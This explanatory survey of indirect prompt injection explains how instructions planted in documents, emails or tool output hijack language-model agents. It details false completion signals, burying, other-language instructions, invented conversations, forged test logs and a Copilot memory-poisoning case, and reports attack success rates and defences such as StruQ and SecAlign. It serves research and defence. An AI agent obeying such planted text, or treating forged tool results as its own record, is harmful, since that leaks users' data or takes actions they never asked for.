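# Indirect prompt injection in documents and retrieved content: other languages, burying, and false completion signals

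## How text in a document can act as an instruction

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model (LLM). An outsider puts an instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the model treats it as an instruction to follow when it reads that content while working on someone else's request. AI agents, which are programs in which the model calls tools as well as producing text, are the most exposed because they can search the web, open attachments, send messages and run commands. A hijacked chatbot can mislead its user, but a hijacked agent with access to a mailbox can also forward the user's files to a stranger.

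The term "indirect prompt injection" dates from February 2023. Researchers already knew of prompt injection by users, who type text that overrides the developer's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) studied attacks by someone other than the user. Products such as Bing Chat had begun to fetch web pages and pass them to the model, and the team found that text on a page could steer the answer, even when a human visitor could not see that text. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that processing a stranger's page comes close to running a stranger's code. An older example of the same problem is SQL injection, in which a database runs part of a web form as a command because the program that built the query did not keep data and commands separate.

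An outsider can word and place the instruction in many ways, three of which researchers have studied specifically: writing it in a language other than the user's, burying it among legitimate content, and putting it after a false signal that the user's task is already finished. All three reach the model by the same route.

### From the supplier's file to the model's context

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an agent to summarise a supplier's quarterly report on deliveries. Somebody at the supplier has added a sentence requesting that any summary contain the word "heron". The word is harmless and makes a convenient test, since nothing in the manager's request or the rest of the report would prompt it, and anyone can check whether it appears. The report is the carrier, and the added sentence is the injected instruction.

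To get the report, the agent makes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software executes, such as searching the mailbox, opening the attachment, or fetching the page. The outsider doesn't need direct access to the agent, only a file placed where the agent will read it. Greshake and colleagues distinguished two ways of placing it. In passive delivery, the text sits somewhere public, on a web page that a search may return or in a code repository that a programming assistant draws on. In active delivery, the outsider sends it, most simply as an email to someone whose assistant reads the inbox.

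Software then converts the file to plain text and discards much of what a human reader would use to judge it, such as font, colour and position on the page. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) use a job applicant's CV as the running example in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, and note that a PDF converter extracts white letters on a white page like any others. After conversion, the request for "heron" is another line of plain text among the delivery figures. Outsiders also hide text in web pages.

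Finally, the agent's program copies the extracted text into the model's context, the input the model uses to produce its next words. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, locates the weakness at this step. In its January 2025 technical blog *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, CAISI says that current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into a single input. Liu and colleagues express this in symbols. The model normally receives *u* ⊕ *D*, where *u* is the user's request, *D* is the report's own text and ⊕ joins two texts end to end. When an attacker injects an instruction *i*, the model receives *u* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *i*, with no physical barrier between the parts.

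### An authority ranking that the model has to learn

Real agents hold more than a request and a document. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the context as

C = (s, u, d)

where *s* is the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), *u* is the user's message, and *d* is the data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memories. In the example, *s* describes an office assistant with access to email, *u* asks for a summary, and *d* holds the extracted report. The model should follow *s* and *u*, and treat *d* purely as material to work on. An indirect injection is text placed in *d* that the model nonetheless treats as an instruction with authority.

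The ranking behind this comes largely from OpenAI. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank tool output. Later work keeps this order and refines the levels. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks conversation history between user messages and tool output. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types of current commercial interfaces into three levels. Some of these interfaces send a tool's result inside a user message, but the paper still places the result at tool level.

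A computer's operating system enforces a ranking of this kind. The processor blocks ordinary programs from performing certain operations, however the request is written. An LLM has no equivalent, because every token (a word or piece of a word) enters one sequence, and any token can influence what the model writes next. Developers insert special tokens to mark where a user's message or a tool's result begins, but these markers are also input, and they get their meaning only from training. Wallace and colleagues compared this situation to a machine running every instruction with the highest privileges.

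"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to prioritize instructions by their source. For legitimate requests, the researchers split a compound instruction, such as "write a twenty-line poem in Spanish", across levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole instruction at once. For illegitimate requests, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and trained the first to answer as if the planted text were absent. After this fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo became much more robust, even to some kinds of attack that were not in the training data. But the model learned a tendency with an error rate, so an attacker can look for wordings on which it fails.

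Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activations to find out why prompt injection works. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role markers and trained a simple classifier on the activations. Because only the markers varied, the classifier could learn only their effect on the activations. They then gave it messages written in the style of a user but wrapped in the markers of a tool result. If the markers determined the role, the classifier should have labelled these messages "tool". Instead, it assigned 76 to 88 per cent probability to "user" and always less than 20 per cent to "tool". They also planted the same command in web pages under 212 different framings and had an agent summarise the pages. Over 1,000 trials, the command succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the classifier's "user" score was lowest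 and 70 per cent where it was highest.

That is good evidence that models infer who is speaking partly from how the text reads. But the team probed only four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, much smaller than the largest commercial systems, and a change of framing may raise compliance in ways the classifier doesn't measure. The result still fits the general picture, in which a marker is one of several cues and the outsider controls the rest.

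A model trained to ignore every instruction in *d* would also ignore those the user wants it to follow. Wallace and colleagues assumed, as a simplification, that models should ignore all such instructions during browsing and tool use. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a sentence telling the reader to send the completed report to an address below. That sentence is content to describe if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user wants the document's instructions carried out. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* likewise defines its terms so that no message is inherently an instruction or data. A filter that deletes every imperative from incoming documents would therefore stop many attacks, but it would also prevent much of the work that people buy agents to do.

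### Direct injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and places the overriding text in *u*, for instance by typing new orders into a translation service. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear when a user pastes someone else's text into the chat. According to the authority rankings that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, text quoted in a user's message has no authority of its own, so a report pasted into *u* should have the same authority as one fetched into *d*. But the pasted report is even harder for the model to recognize as quoted text, because no tool marker separates it from the user's request.

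A jailbreak attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Damianakis and Psounis define jailbreaks by this target and injections by their method, which is overriding the instructions of an application or a user. An attack can be both or only one. Making a translation tool write computer code is just an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Tricking a model that has no system prompt into answering a forbidden question is just a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) fits both into one ranking, in which a jailbreak is a user's instruction overriding a system-level safety rule and an injection is a tool's response overriding the user's instruction.

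"Heron" is not a dangerous word, so a model trained to refuse dangerous requests has no basis for refusing the one in the supplier's report. The request is wrong only because it comes from the report rather than the user. Many harmful injections similarly ask for actions that are routine when the user requests them, such as forwarding an email.

### One request written four ways

The supplier can make the same request plainly, in another language, buried in other text, or after a false completion signal. The table adapts notation that Liu and colleagues used in 2023 for the plain request and the false completion signal. The notation also fits the other two.

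| Version | Order of the text in the report | What changes from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | *D* ⊕ *i*: the report, then the request for "heron" in English | – |
| Other language | *D* ⊕ *t(i)*: the report, then the same request in, say, Hungarian | The language of the request |
| Buried | *D₁* ⊕ *i* ⊕ *D₂*: part of the report, the request, the rest of the report | Position and surroundings, and often the wording |
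| After a false completion signal | *D* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *i*: the report, text resembling a finished summary or a notice that the summary is done, then the request | The text just before the request |

Each version bets on something different. The translated request relies on the model reading more languages than the people or filters that check its input. A buried request has ordinary business text on both sides, and its author may phrase it as one more routine remark about how to handle the report. The false completion signal works on the sequence of events: if the summary already seems to exist, the next instruction in line can pass for the next task. (Damianakis and Psounis, who sort attacks by construction, class this last device as spoofing of a trusted source, and language switching and burial in noise as obfuscation.)

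The phrase "multilingual context burying" combines two variables, language and placement, which experiments usually vary separately. Studying them together requires at least four conditions: English at the end, English in the middle, Hungarian at the end, and Hungarian in the middle. Comparing only the first with the last can show a difference, but not whether language, placement, or both caused it. Adding the two separately measured effects doesn't give the joint effect either, because a Hungarian sentence may well stand out more in the middle of an English report than an English sentence would.

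An injected instruction can be in a different language from the user's request, the document that carries it, or both. For example, if an English-speaking manager asks a model to read a Hungarian report, an instruction injected in Hungarian differs from the language of the request but matches the rest of the report.

### What counts as a success

If the agent returns a sound summary with "heron" in it, the model has followed the injected instruction and finished the user's task without causing harm. If the injected instruction instead asks the agent to email the report to an outside address, the model may try to send the email but get the address wrong, in which case it followed the instruction without completing the harmful action. It may also send the email and deliver the summary, so that the manager notices nothing, or send the email and drop the summary, which would at least alert her.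 Chang and colleagues call an injection task-preserving or task-disrupting according to whether it aims to leave the user's original task intact. A request for one extra word is task-preserving, while an instruction to reply with only a single fixed word is task-disrupting.

Studies differ in what they count as a successful injection. CAISI counted a hijacking only when the agent completed the attacker's task. Its tasks ranged from sending one innocuous email to a sequence in which the agent emails out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, deletes the originals and the sent message, and then sends a ransom note. A low hijacking rate on the longer task could mean that the model resisted the instructions, or that it tried to follow them but failed to complete every step.

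To help distinguish resistance to an attack from inability to do the attacker's task, Liu and colleagues scored each attack twice. The first score compares the model's output with the correct answer to the attacker's task, and the second compares it with the same model's answer when given that task directly. For their strongest attack, averaged over ten models, the first score was 0.62 and the second 0.78. Some of the apparent resistance in the first score therefore comes from models doing the attacker's task badly.

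The security firm Gray Swan used a stricter test in a public competition it ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most of the competition's scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but its published success rate is 8.5 per cent because only about half of those attempts also passed the check on the reply.

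### How to read a success rate

An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried, so it depends on what counts as a try. Participants in the competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2 per cent of attempts, the rate Dziemian and colleagues report, or 12.8 per cent of submissions.

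Published rates for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, vary widely. They come from the competition, from Anthropic's test of its browser agent against an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work, and from a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Rate for Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Source |
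|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Successes among all attempts by competitors | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 2.5% | Successes among 2,679 stored attacks, each of which had already worked on some model | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 35.1% | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded (13 of 37) | Dziemian and colleagues |
| 8.0% | Successes of the automated attacker, with no safeguards beyond the model | Anthropic |
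| 4.7% | Success of a "very strong" attack in one attempt | The Decoder |
| 33.6% | At least one success in 10 attempts | The Decoder |
| 63% | At least one success in 100 attempts | The Decoder |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The rate per attempt measures how often a given hostile document will work. The rate per scenario measures how many uses of a developer's products someone has found a way to break, and it can only rise as attempts accumulate. The rate over *k* attempts measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, and readers try to calculate this rate themselves more often than the others.

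The calculation is short. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent.

Real attempts, however, are not independent, and repeated attempts succeed less often than the formula predicts. At 4.7 per cent per attempt, the formula predicts a success rate of 38 per cent within 10 attempts and 99 per cent within 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6 and 63 per cent. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes newer results that show the same gap. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time in a single attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15,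 against a predicted 3.0. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent, against a predicted 7.2. CAISI ran five attacks 25 times each on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57 per cent for one attempt to 80 per cent for 25, whereas 25 independent attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

Much of the gap probably comes from averaging over unequal cases. If attacks succeed 4 per cent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate is 2 per cent. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 87 per cent in the vulnerable half and zero in the other. The average is then about 43 per cent, well short of the 64 per cent expected if every scenario had a 2 per cent success rate. Repetition helps an attacker only where the attack has some chance of working, and CAISI did find large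 differences between its five tasks.

Adaptation can make attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that the fiftieth attempt is no better than the first, but a competitor who sees why an attack failed will change it, and one who finds a wording that works will reuse it. Dziemian and colleagues traced 63 successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, to minor variations on a single template. Successful attacks on several models also accumulated faster at certain points in the competition, possibly because participants had just found a strategy worth repeating. A success rate measured with a fixed list of attacks is therefore closer to a minimum for an attacker who adapts.

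If an outsider sends a document containing an injected instruction to many people, the expected number of successes is the number of recipients times the average success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. For example, a report that works on 2 per cent of agents and reaches 10,000 of them will hijack 200 on average. Dependence between attempts affects the spread around that average. If most recipients run the same model behind the same filter, the report may hijack almost none of their agents on a given day, or a great many at once.

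## False completion signals: how they are built and how often they work

A false completion signal *r* sits between the supplier's report *D* and the injected instruction *i*, here the request for "heron":

*D* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *i*

If the supplier can guess what the manager will ask for, *r* can be a specific fake answer, such as two sentences written like a summary of the delivery figures and labelled as one. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence about owls followed by a shorter sentence labelled as its summary. If the supplier can't guess, a bare notice that the task is complete fits any request. Liu and colleagues used the bare notice in all their experiments, so they didn't measure how much a fake answer matched to the request would have added.

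They credit the idea to Simon Willison, a programmer who has blogged about prompt injection since September 2022 and who published the post "Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection" in May 2023. Delimiters are marks, such as triple quotation marks, that a developer puts around outside text so that the model will treat it as data. A fake answer doesn't have to break out of the delimiters, because the whole sequence of events it imitates can fit inside them. The paper that introduced the HouYi attack appeared in the same year, but Liu and colleagues classify HouYi as an attack by an application's own users, who can query the application repeatedly while they write the text. A supplier who plants a sentence in a report usually gets no such feedback.

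Liu and colleagues also built a combined attack:

*D* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *c* ⊕ *g* ⊕ *i*

Here *c* is a special character such as a line break, and *g* is a sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Because the combined attack changes three things at once, a high success rate doesn't show how much the false completion signal contributed.

### Three claims a signal can make

The broadest false completion signal is a notice that the whole task is complete. If the model accepts it, the model has nothing left to do for the manager, and the request for "heron" is the only open item in the context. The outsider can write this notice without knowing anything about the agent or the user's request.

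Other false completion signals mark only one step of the user's task as finished. Suppose a programming agent has to run a project's tests before it merges a change, and an attacker has put a fake test log showing no failures in one of the project's files. If the agent mistakes the log for its own tool's output, it may skip the tests and merge. The file doesn't need to contain an injected instruction, because merging is already the next step in the agent's plan. But the attacker does need to know or guess what the tool's output looks like.

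An attacker can also make it look as if the conversation has moved on by putting an invented exchange in the document. In this exchange, a user and an assistant finish with the document, talk about something else and then arrive at the attacker's request. The attacker only needs to know the document's subject to write it.

### Why a finished answer might invite a new instruction

The way developers train chat models may explain why false completion signals work. Training conversations alternate between instructions and answers, so the text right after a finished answer nearly always comes from the user and usually asks for something. A model that has learned this pattern may treat the sentence after a fake answer in a document as the user's next turn. This would fit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's finding that models infer who is speaking partly from how the text reads.

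But other explanations predict the same thing. The fake answer may help simply by separating the injected instruction from the text around it, in which case a blank line would also help the attack. Or the model may keep some track of whether the user's request has been satisfied, and may treat a forged summary as the real one regardless of who seems to speak next.

An experiment could tell these explanations apart by changing only *r*. Replacing the fake answer with a neutral sentence of the same length, set off in the same way, would measure the effect of separation. If the pattern of turns matters, labels close to the model's real role markers should work better than unfamiliar ones. If the state of the task matters, a fake summary should work better than an equally polished answer to a different question.

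Comparing chat models with models that have had no chat training would have limited value, because a model that was never trained to follow instructions ignores injected ones whatever precedes them. Liu and colleagues mention a defence, Jatmo, that starts from such a model. It would be fairer to compare models trained on single exchanges with models trained on long conversations.

No study described here ran these tests as such, though several of their results bear on them.

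### Early results on chat models

Liu and colleagues took seven ordinary language tasks, among them spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation. Each served both as the user's task and as the injected one, which gives 49 combinations, and for each combination the team scored 100 randomly drawn pairs of texts. They compared all five attacks on two models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In the table, 1 would be a perfect score on the injected task. The last row, an average of the paper's figures, is what the models scored when they received the injected task directly, with no attack involved. (The combined score for GPT-4 is likewise an average of the paper's scores for the seven user's tasks.)

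| What precedes the injected instruction | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain attack) | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| A special character such as a line break | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A sentence telling the model to ignore earlier instructions | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A false completion signal | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| All three (combined attack) | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| No attack: the injected task given directly | 0.76 | 0.75 |

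The plain attack left little room for improvement. On GPT-4 it scored 0.14 below what the model achieved when a user gave it the same task directly, and adding a false completion signal closed 0.08 of that gap. On PaLM 2 the signal closed 0.04 of a 0.13 gap. A special character closed half as much as the false signal on both models, so part of the signal's effect may well come from separating the injected task from the text before it. With the combined attack, GPT-4 did the injected task almost as well as when a user requested it.

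The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because GPT-4 received the user's task as a system message and the document as a user message. Under the rankings developers adopted later, the document would have a user's authority, which is more than a web page fetched by a tool should have.

Liu and colleagues tested only the combined attack on all ten models, and it tended to work better on larger ones. The correlation between a model's size and the attack's average score was 0.63. They suspect that larger models follow instructions better, including injected ones. Greater skill at the injected tasks doesn't seem to explain the result, because the correlation was 0.64 for their second score, which compares each model only with its own answer to the same task. But with only ten models, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about one time in 20 (*p* is about 0.05). The calculation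 also uses an outside estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not disclose its size. The finding predates most of the training that developers now do against prompt injection.

### No gain in Agent Security Bench

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the same five attacks on agents that can call tools, rather than on a model that labels a text message. The tests covered 13 models and ten settings, such as finance, e-commerce and IT management. The injected text arrived in a tool's response and instructed the agent to use a particular attack tool, which the researchers had added to its toolkit. An attack succeeded if the agent used that tool. The tools were simulations that returned fixed outputs.

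| Attack through a tool's response | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 28.0% | 7.5% |
| Special character | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 27.3% | 9.5% |
| False completion signal | 26.6% | 8.2% |
| Combined | 28.0% | 10.3% |

The false signal did slightly worse than the plain attack, but the difference could be due to chance. The combined attack, which was clearly the most effective in Liu and colleagues' experiments, brought no improvement here and was refused more often than any other.

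Two features of the benchmark may hide an effect. First, even the plain attack insists that the agent strictly follow the instruction and use no other tools, and every other attack adds something to that text. A two-word notice of completion may add little to wording this forceful. Second, the averages include many models that made poor agents. With no attack present, seven of the 13 completed fewer than 11 per cent of the ordinary tasks, and the weakest, Mixtral 8x7B, completed none. Averaged over the five attacks, the injections succeeded 5 per cent of the time on Mixtral, compared with 60 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 62 per cent on GPT-4o. A low rate on a model like Mixtral may reflect general difficulty using tools, and including such models in the averages shrinks any difference between the attacks.

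When the attacker typed the same text into the user's own request, the attacks ranked differently. The plain attack succeeded in 70.5 per cent of cases, the false completion signal in 71.9 per cent and the combined attack in 78.4 per cent. The added text could therefore make a difference to these models, but the false completion signal alone raised the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for the combined attack.

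### A gradual change of topic

*TopicAttack* (2025) tests a signal of the third kind, a conversation that has moved on. Its premise is that an injected instruction often fails because it is unrelated to the text around it. To make the change of subject more gradual, the attack adds an invented conversation to the end of the document. The conversation begins with a one-word reply from the assistant that appears to complete the user's request, followed by five exchanges between user and assistant. The first exchange is about the document's subject, the later ones move gradually towards the outsider's, and the injected instruction comes as the user's next turn. In one of the paper's examples, a passage on the land area of Jacksonville is followed by a conversation that moves to the city's coffee shops and then to a request for a coffee advertisement. In the supplier's report, the exchanges might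 move from late deliveries to a flooded depot, then to the marsh beside it and the birds that live there.

GPT-4o wrote the exchanges automatically. The attacker in this study knows the document but not the user's request, the model or its real role markers, so the conversation uses made-up labels for the two speakers. The injected text ends with a reminder to disregard any later instructions.

The researchers tried this and the older attacks on chatbots that answer questions from a retrieved passage, injecting requests for advertisements, phishing links or propaganda. They also tried the attacks on agents, using 510 cases from an existing benchmark in which the injected instruction is to take a harmful action, such as transferring money. Seven models were in both tests: four open-weight models with 70 to 405 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These are averages of the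 published rates for those seven models, with no defence in place.

| Attack | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 32% | 82% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 63% | 84% |
| False completion signal | 81% | 85% |
| Combined | 93% | 85% |
| Gradual change of topic | 99% | 93% |

Adding a false completion signal to the plain attack raised its success rate by 49 percentage points on chatbots but only 3 on agents. The small gain on agents agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result, and is only partly explained by the plain attack already succeeding often. GPT-4.1 followed the plain instruction in just 51 per cent of agent cases, yet the false signal raised that only to 56 per cent. When the same model was used as a chatbot, the signal raised the rate from 29 to 63 per cent.

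It is unclear why agents respond so much less, because the two tests also differ in what the injected instruction asks for and in what counts as success. One possible reason is that an agent reading a tool's result is in the middle of a job and will normally take another action next, so a request for one more action fits without any sign that something has ended. A chatbot that has read a passage only has to answer the question, so an attacker who wants something else has to make it look as if the answer has already been given.

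Only the version with a gradual change of topic still clearly helped against agents, raising the attack's success rate from 66 to 88 per cent on GPT-4o and from 51 to 79 per cent on GPT-4.1. All these models are older than the current leading ones, so the differences between attacks are more useful than the rates themselves.

### What the ablations show about the mechanism

*TopicAttack* tested special characters alone on chatbots and found that they raised the average success rate from 32 to 40 per cent, far short of the 81 per cent for a false completion signal. Separation can therefore explain only a small part of the effect on these models. The paper also tested an order to ignore earlier instructions. This worked about as well as the false signal on the four open-weight models, but on OpenAI's three models it succeeded 42 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the false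 signal. OpenAI may have trained its models to resist explicit orders of that kind, whereas a fake answer contains no order to recognise.

Another experiment kept the simple false completion signal but changed its labels. It replaced the headings that usually mark the fake response and the new instruction with the bracketed speaker names from the gradual attack. On Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, this cut the success rate from 85 to 55 per cent on one set of questions and from 80 to 36 per cent on another. On Qwen2 7B, it changed the rate by less than one percentage point. How a boundary looks can therefore matter a great deal, as the chat-training explanation predicts. But that explanation also predicts that success rises as the labels get closer to the model's real markers, and the experiment did not rank the labels by closeness.

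Success also depends on the position of the injected text, which came at the end of the passage in the main experiments. When the researchers put it at a random point instead, the success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 29 to 6 per cent for the plain attack and from 63 to 29 per cent for the false completion signal. If a document continues after a fake answer, that is some evidence that nothing has finished. The gradual attack lost less than one point, and the combined attack fell only from 98 to 88 per cent. Comparing a buried instruction with a false completion signal at the end of a file therefore changes both technique and position, and these results suggest that position alone can halve a success rate.

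Repeating the user's request after the document had a similar effect. On GPT-4o it reduced the success rate of the false signal from 85 to 10 per cent and that of the gradual attack from 100 to 60 per cent. The repeated request contradicts the claim that the user has already had an answer, and the closing reminder in the gradual attack is meant to counter this. Without a defence, the reminder makes almost no difference. Llama 3 8B followed the injected instruction in 88 per cent of cases with or without it. When the researchers repeated the user's request, the reminder raised that model's rate from 56 to 80 per cent. It also helped against SecAlign, which trains a model to keep to the user's original instruction, raising the rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 60 to 91 per cent.

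To explain the gradual attack's success, the researchers measured how predictable the injected instruction was, given all the text in the prompt, and how much of the model's attention went to it rather than to the user's request. Attention scores measure how strongly a model weighs each earlier token when it produces the next. The invented conversation made the instruction more predictable and drew more attention to it, and attacks with a higher share of attention succeeded more often. These findings are correlations, and the invented conversation is also much longer than a one-word reply and contains many more false boundaries between speakers. The researchers did not test five exchanges without the drift between topics, so it is unknown how much the gradual change itself contributes.

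### Training against the plain attack

StruQ, a defence published by Sizhe Chen and colleagues in 2024, trains a model to answer the user's real instruction when the data contains an injected one. *TopicAttack* trained three small models this way, using only the plain attack in the training examples, and then ran the other attacks on them. The table gives attack success rates before and after the training, on questions from two public datasets, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

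| Model and questions | Plain | False completion signal | Gradual change of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 54% → 3% | 85% → 3% | 88% → 99% |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 21% → 1% | 80% → 29% | 92% → 99% |
| Qwen2 7B, SQuAD | 71% → 13% | 97% → 79% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen2 7B, TriviaQA | 27% → 2% | 96% → 93% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 64% → 0.1% | 86% → 46% | 96% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 23% → 0.1% | 90% → 86% | 97% → 98% |

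The last row has the sharpest contrast. After training, Llama 3.1 8B followed about one in 900 plain injected instructions, but 86 per cent of them when a fake answer came first. The model had learned to reject instructions that directly follow a document's text, but not the same instructions after something that looked like the end of an answer. This suggests that the signal not only strengthens an instruction but also makes it look like something other than document text.

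The result depends heavily on the dataset. With the same training, Llama 3 8B resisted the false signal almost completely on SQuAD but much less on TriviaQA. These figures cover only a narrow version of StruQ, whose training examples contained no fake answers, so they don't show how a model would do after training on false completion signals as well. SecAlign's training examples also lacked fake answers, yet all three models trained with it followed the simple false signal at most 10 per cent of the time. Two of the three still followed the gradual attack more than 90 per cent of the time.

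The gradual attack even worked better on Llama 3 8B after StruQ training than before it. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model trained to identify the user's real instruction gives more weight to any text formatted as a user's turn, and the invented conversation contains many such turns.

### Forged tool results

The signals in these experiments all lead up to an injected instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) describes attacks in which the outsider instead supplies false data that imitates something the agent has reason to trust. The data may imitate metadata, such as a resource's identifier or the stated origin of a piece of content. It may also imitate the agent's own working record by copying the format of tool calls and tool responses.

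The test log in the programming example belongs to the second group. It contains no instructions, only a false statement that a step has taken place. The paper still classes such attacks as a form of indirect prompt injection because they similarly lead the agent to do something its user did not intend. But a detector that looks for instructions would find none in the log, and a model trained to ignore every instruction in a document could do so perfectly and still merge the change.

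The researchers report serious vulnerabilities of this general kind in six agents that people use. In three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser), an attacker could make the agent click on things the attacker chose. In three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), an attacker could run their own code or tamper with software that others depend on. The researchers also found the method effective on models tested outside any agent. They blame the design of current agents, which do not isolate trusted from untrusted data.

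A forged result and a fake answer both exploit the fact that the model has to infer from a text's appearance whether an event took place. A forged result is easier to check, because the agent's program has a log of its tool calls and could in principle compare every claimed result with it. The program can also check whether the model has sent the user an answer, but it has no record of whether a summary is good enough to count as finished.

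### Whether the user's task still gets done

An outsider who wants to go unnoticed has a reason to avoid the broadest false signal. If the model treats the summary as already written, it doesn't write one, and the manager receives only the word "heron". The outsider can't easily fix this by also requesting a summary, because he may not know that the manager wanted one.

Chang and colleagues label an injection as task-preserving or task-disrupting by what the attacker intended, so they recommend reporting the outcome separately. For example, an injected instruction to send a report to the attacker as well as to the user's supervisor is task-preserving, even if the agent makes a mistake and the supervisor's copy never arrives. Because the label doesn't depend on what the agent does, researchers can compare runs of the same attack in which the agent behaved differently.

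By this standard the forged test log is task-disrupting, because Chang and colleagues define completion as fulfilling the requirements of the original task, and one of those was to run the tests. The job still looks finished to the user, because the agent reports that it has merged the change. False claims about a single step may be the hardest to notice, since the rest of the work is real.

None of the experiments in this section that report success rates measured whether the application still completed the user's task under attack. Liu and colleagues define prompt injection as making the application do the attacker's task *instead of* the user's, and they scored performance on the user's task only when no attack was present. Zhang and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent does the attacker's task in addition to the user's. However, their injected text forbids the use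 of other tools, and their score records only whether the agent used the attack tool. In *TopicAttack*, a chatbot fails the test if the attacker's content appears anywhere in its reply, so a correct answer about Jacksonville with an advertisement attached counts the same as an advertisement alone. Some of the injected requests call for a reply containing only a link, which would rule out a correct answer, while others allow one.

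The success rates therefore combine attacks that a user would notice at once with attacks that could go unnoticed for months. To separate them, an experiment would have to record whether the model followed the injected instruction and whether it also did what the user asked. A patient attacker benefits most when the model does both. Recording both results could also change how the types of signal compare. The gradual change of topic has the highest success rate against agents when success means only that the agent called the attacker's tool, but an agent that has accepted five invented exchanges may be less likely to return to the user's request than one that has read a single injected sentence.

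An attacker can also skip the false signal and wait for the task to actually end. Chang and colleagues describe a documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that placed the injected instruction in an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot wrote the summary the user had requested, then asked whether it had been helpful. Any reply, positive or negative, caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory for later conversations. By then the user had a genuine summary and no obvious reason to suspect the document.

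## Injected instructions and documents in languages other than English

A supplier who wants to put the request for "heron" in another language only has to translate one sentence. The effect of the translation is harder to measure, because the user's request, the carrier and the injected instruction can each be in a different language. Researchers have varied each of these separately, and we can infer little about the others from a result about one.

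### Four arrangements of languages

In the table, Hungarian stands for any language other than English.

| Arrangement | User's request | Carrier | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign instruction | English | English | Hungarian |
| Foreign carrier | English | Hungarian | English |
| Foreign carrier and instruction | English or Hungarian | Hungarian | Hungarian |
| Foreign request | Hungarian | English | English |

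Most people would picture language switching as something like a Hungarian sentence in an otherwise English report. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, tested this by hiding translated instructions in conference papers. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, put translated instructions in passages that a model had to grade for relevance to a search query.

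Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, instead kept the attack text in English and placed it in documents in 20 other languages. An attacker can do this with little effort by pasting one English sentence into files in any language.

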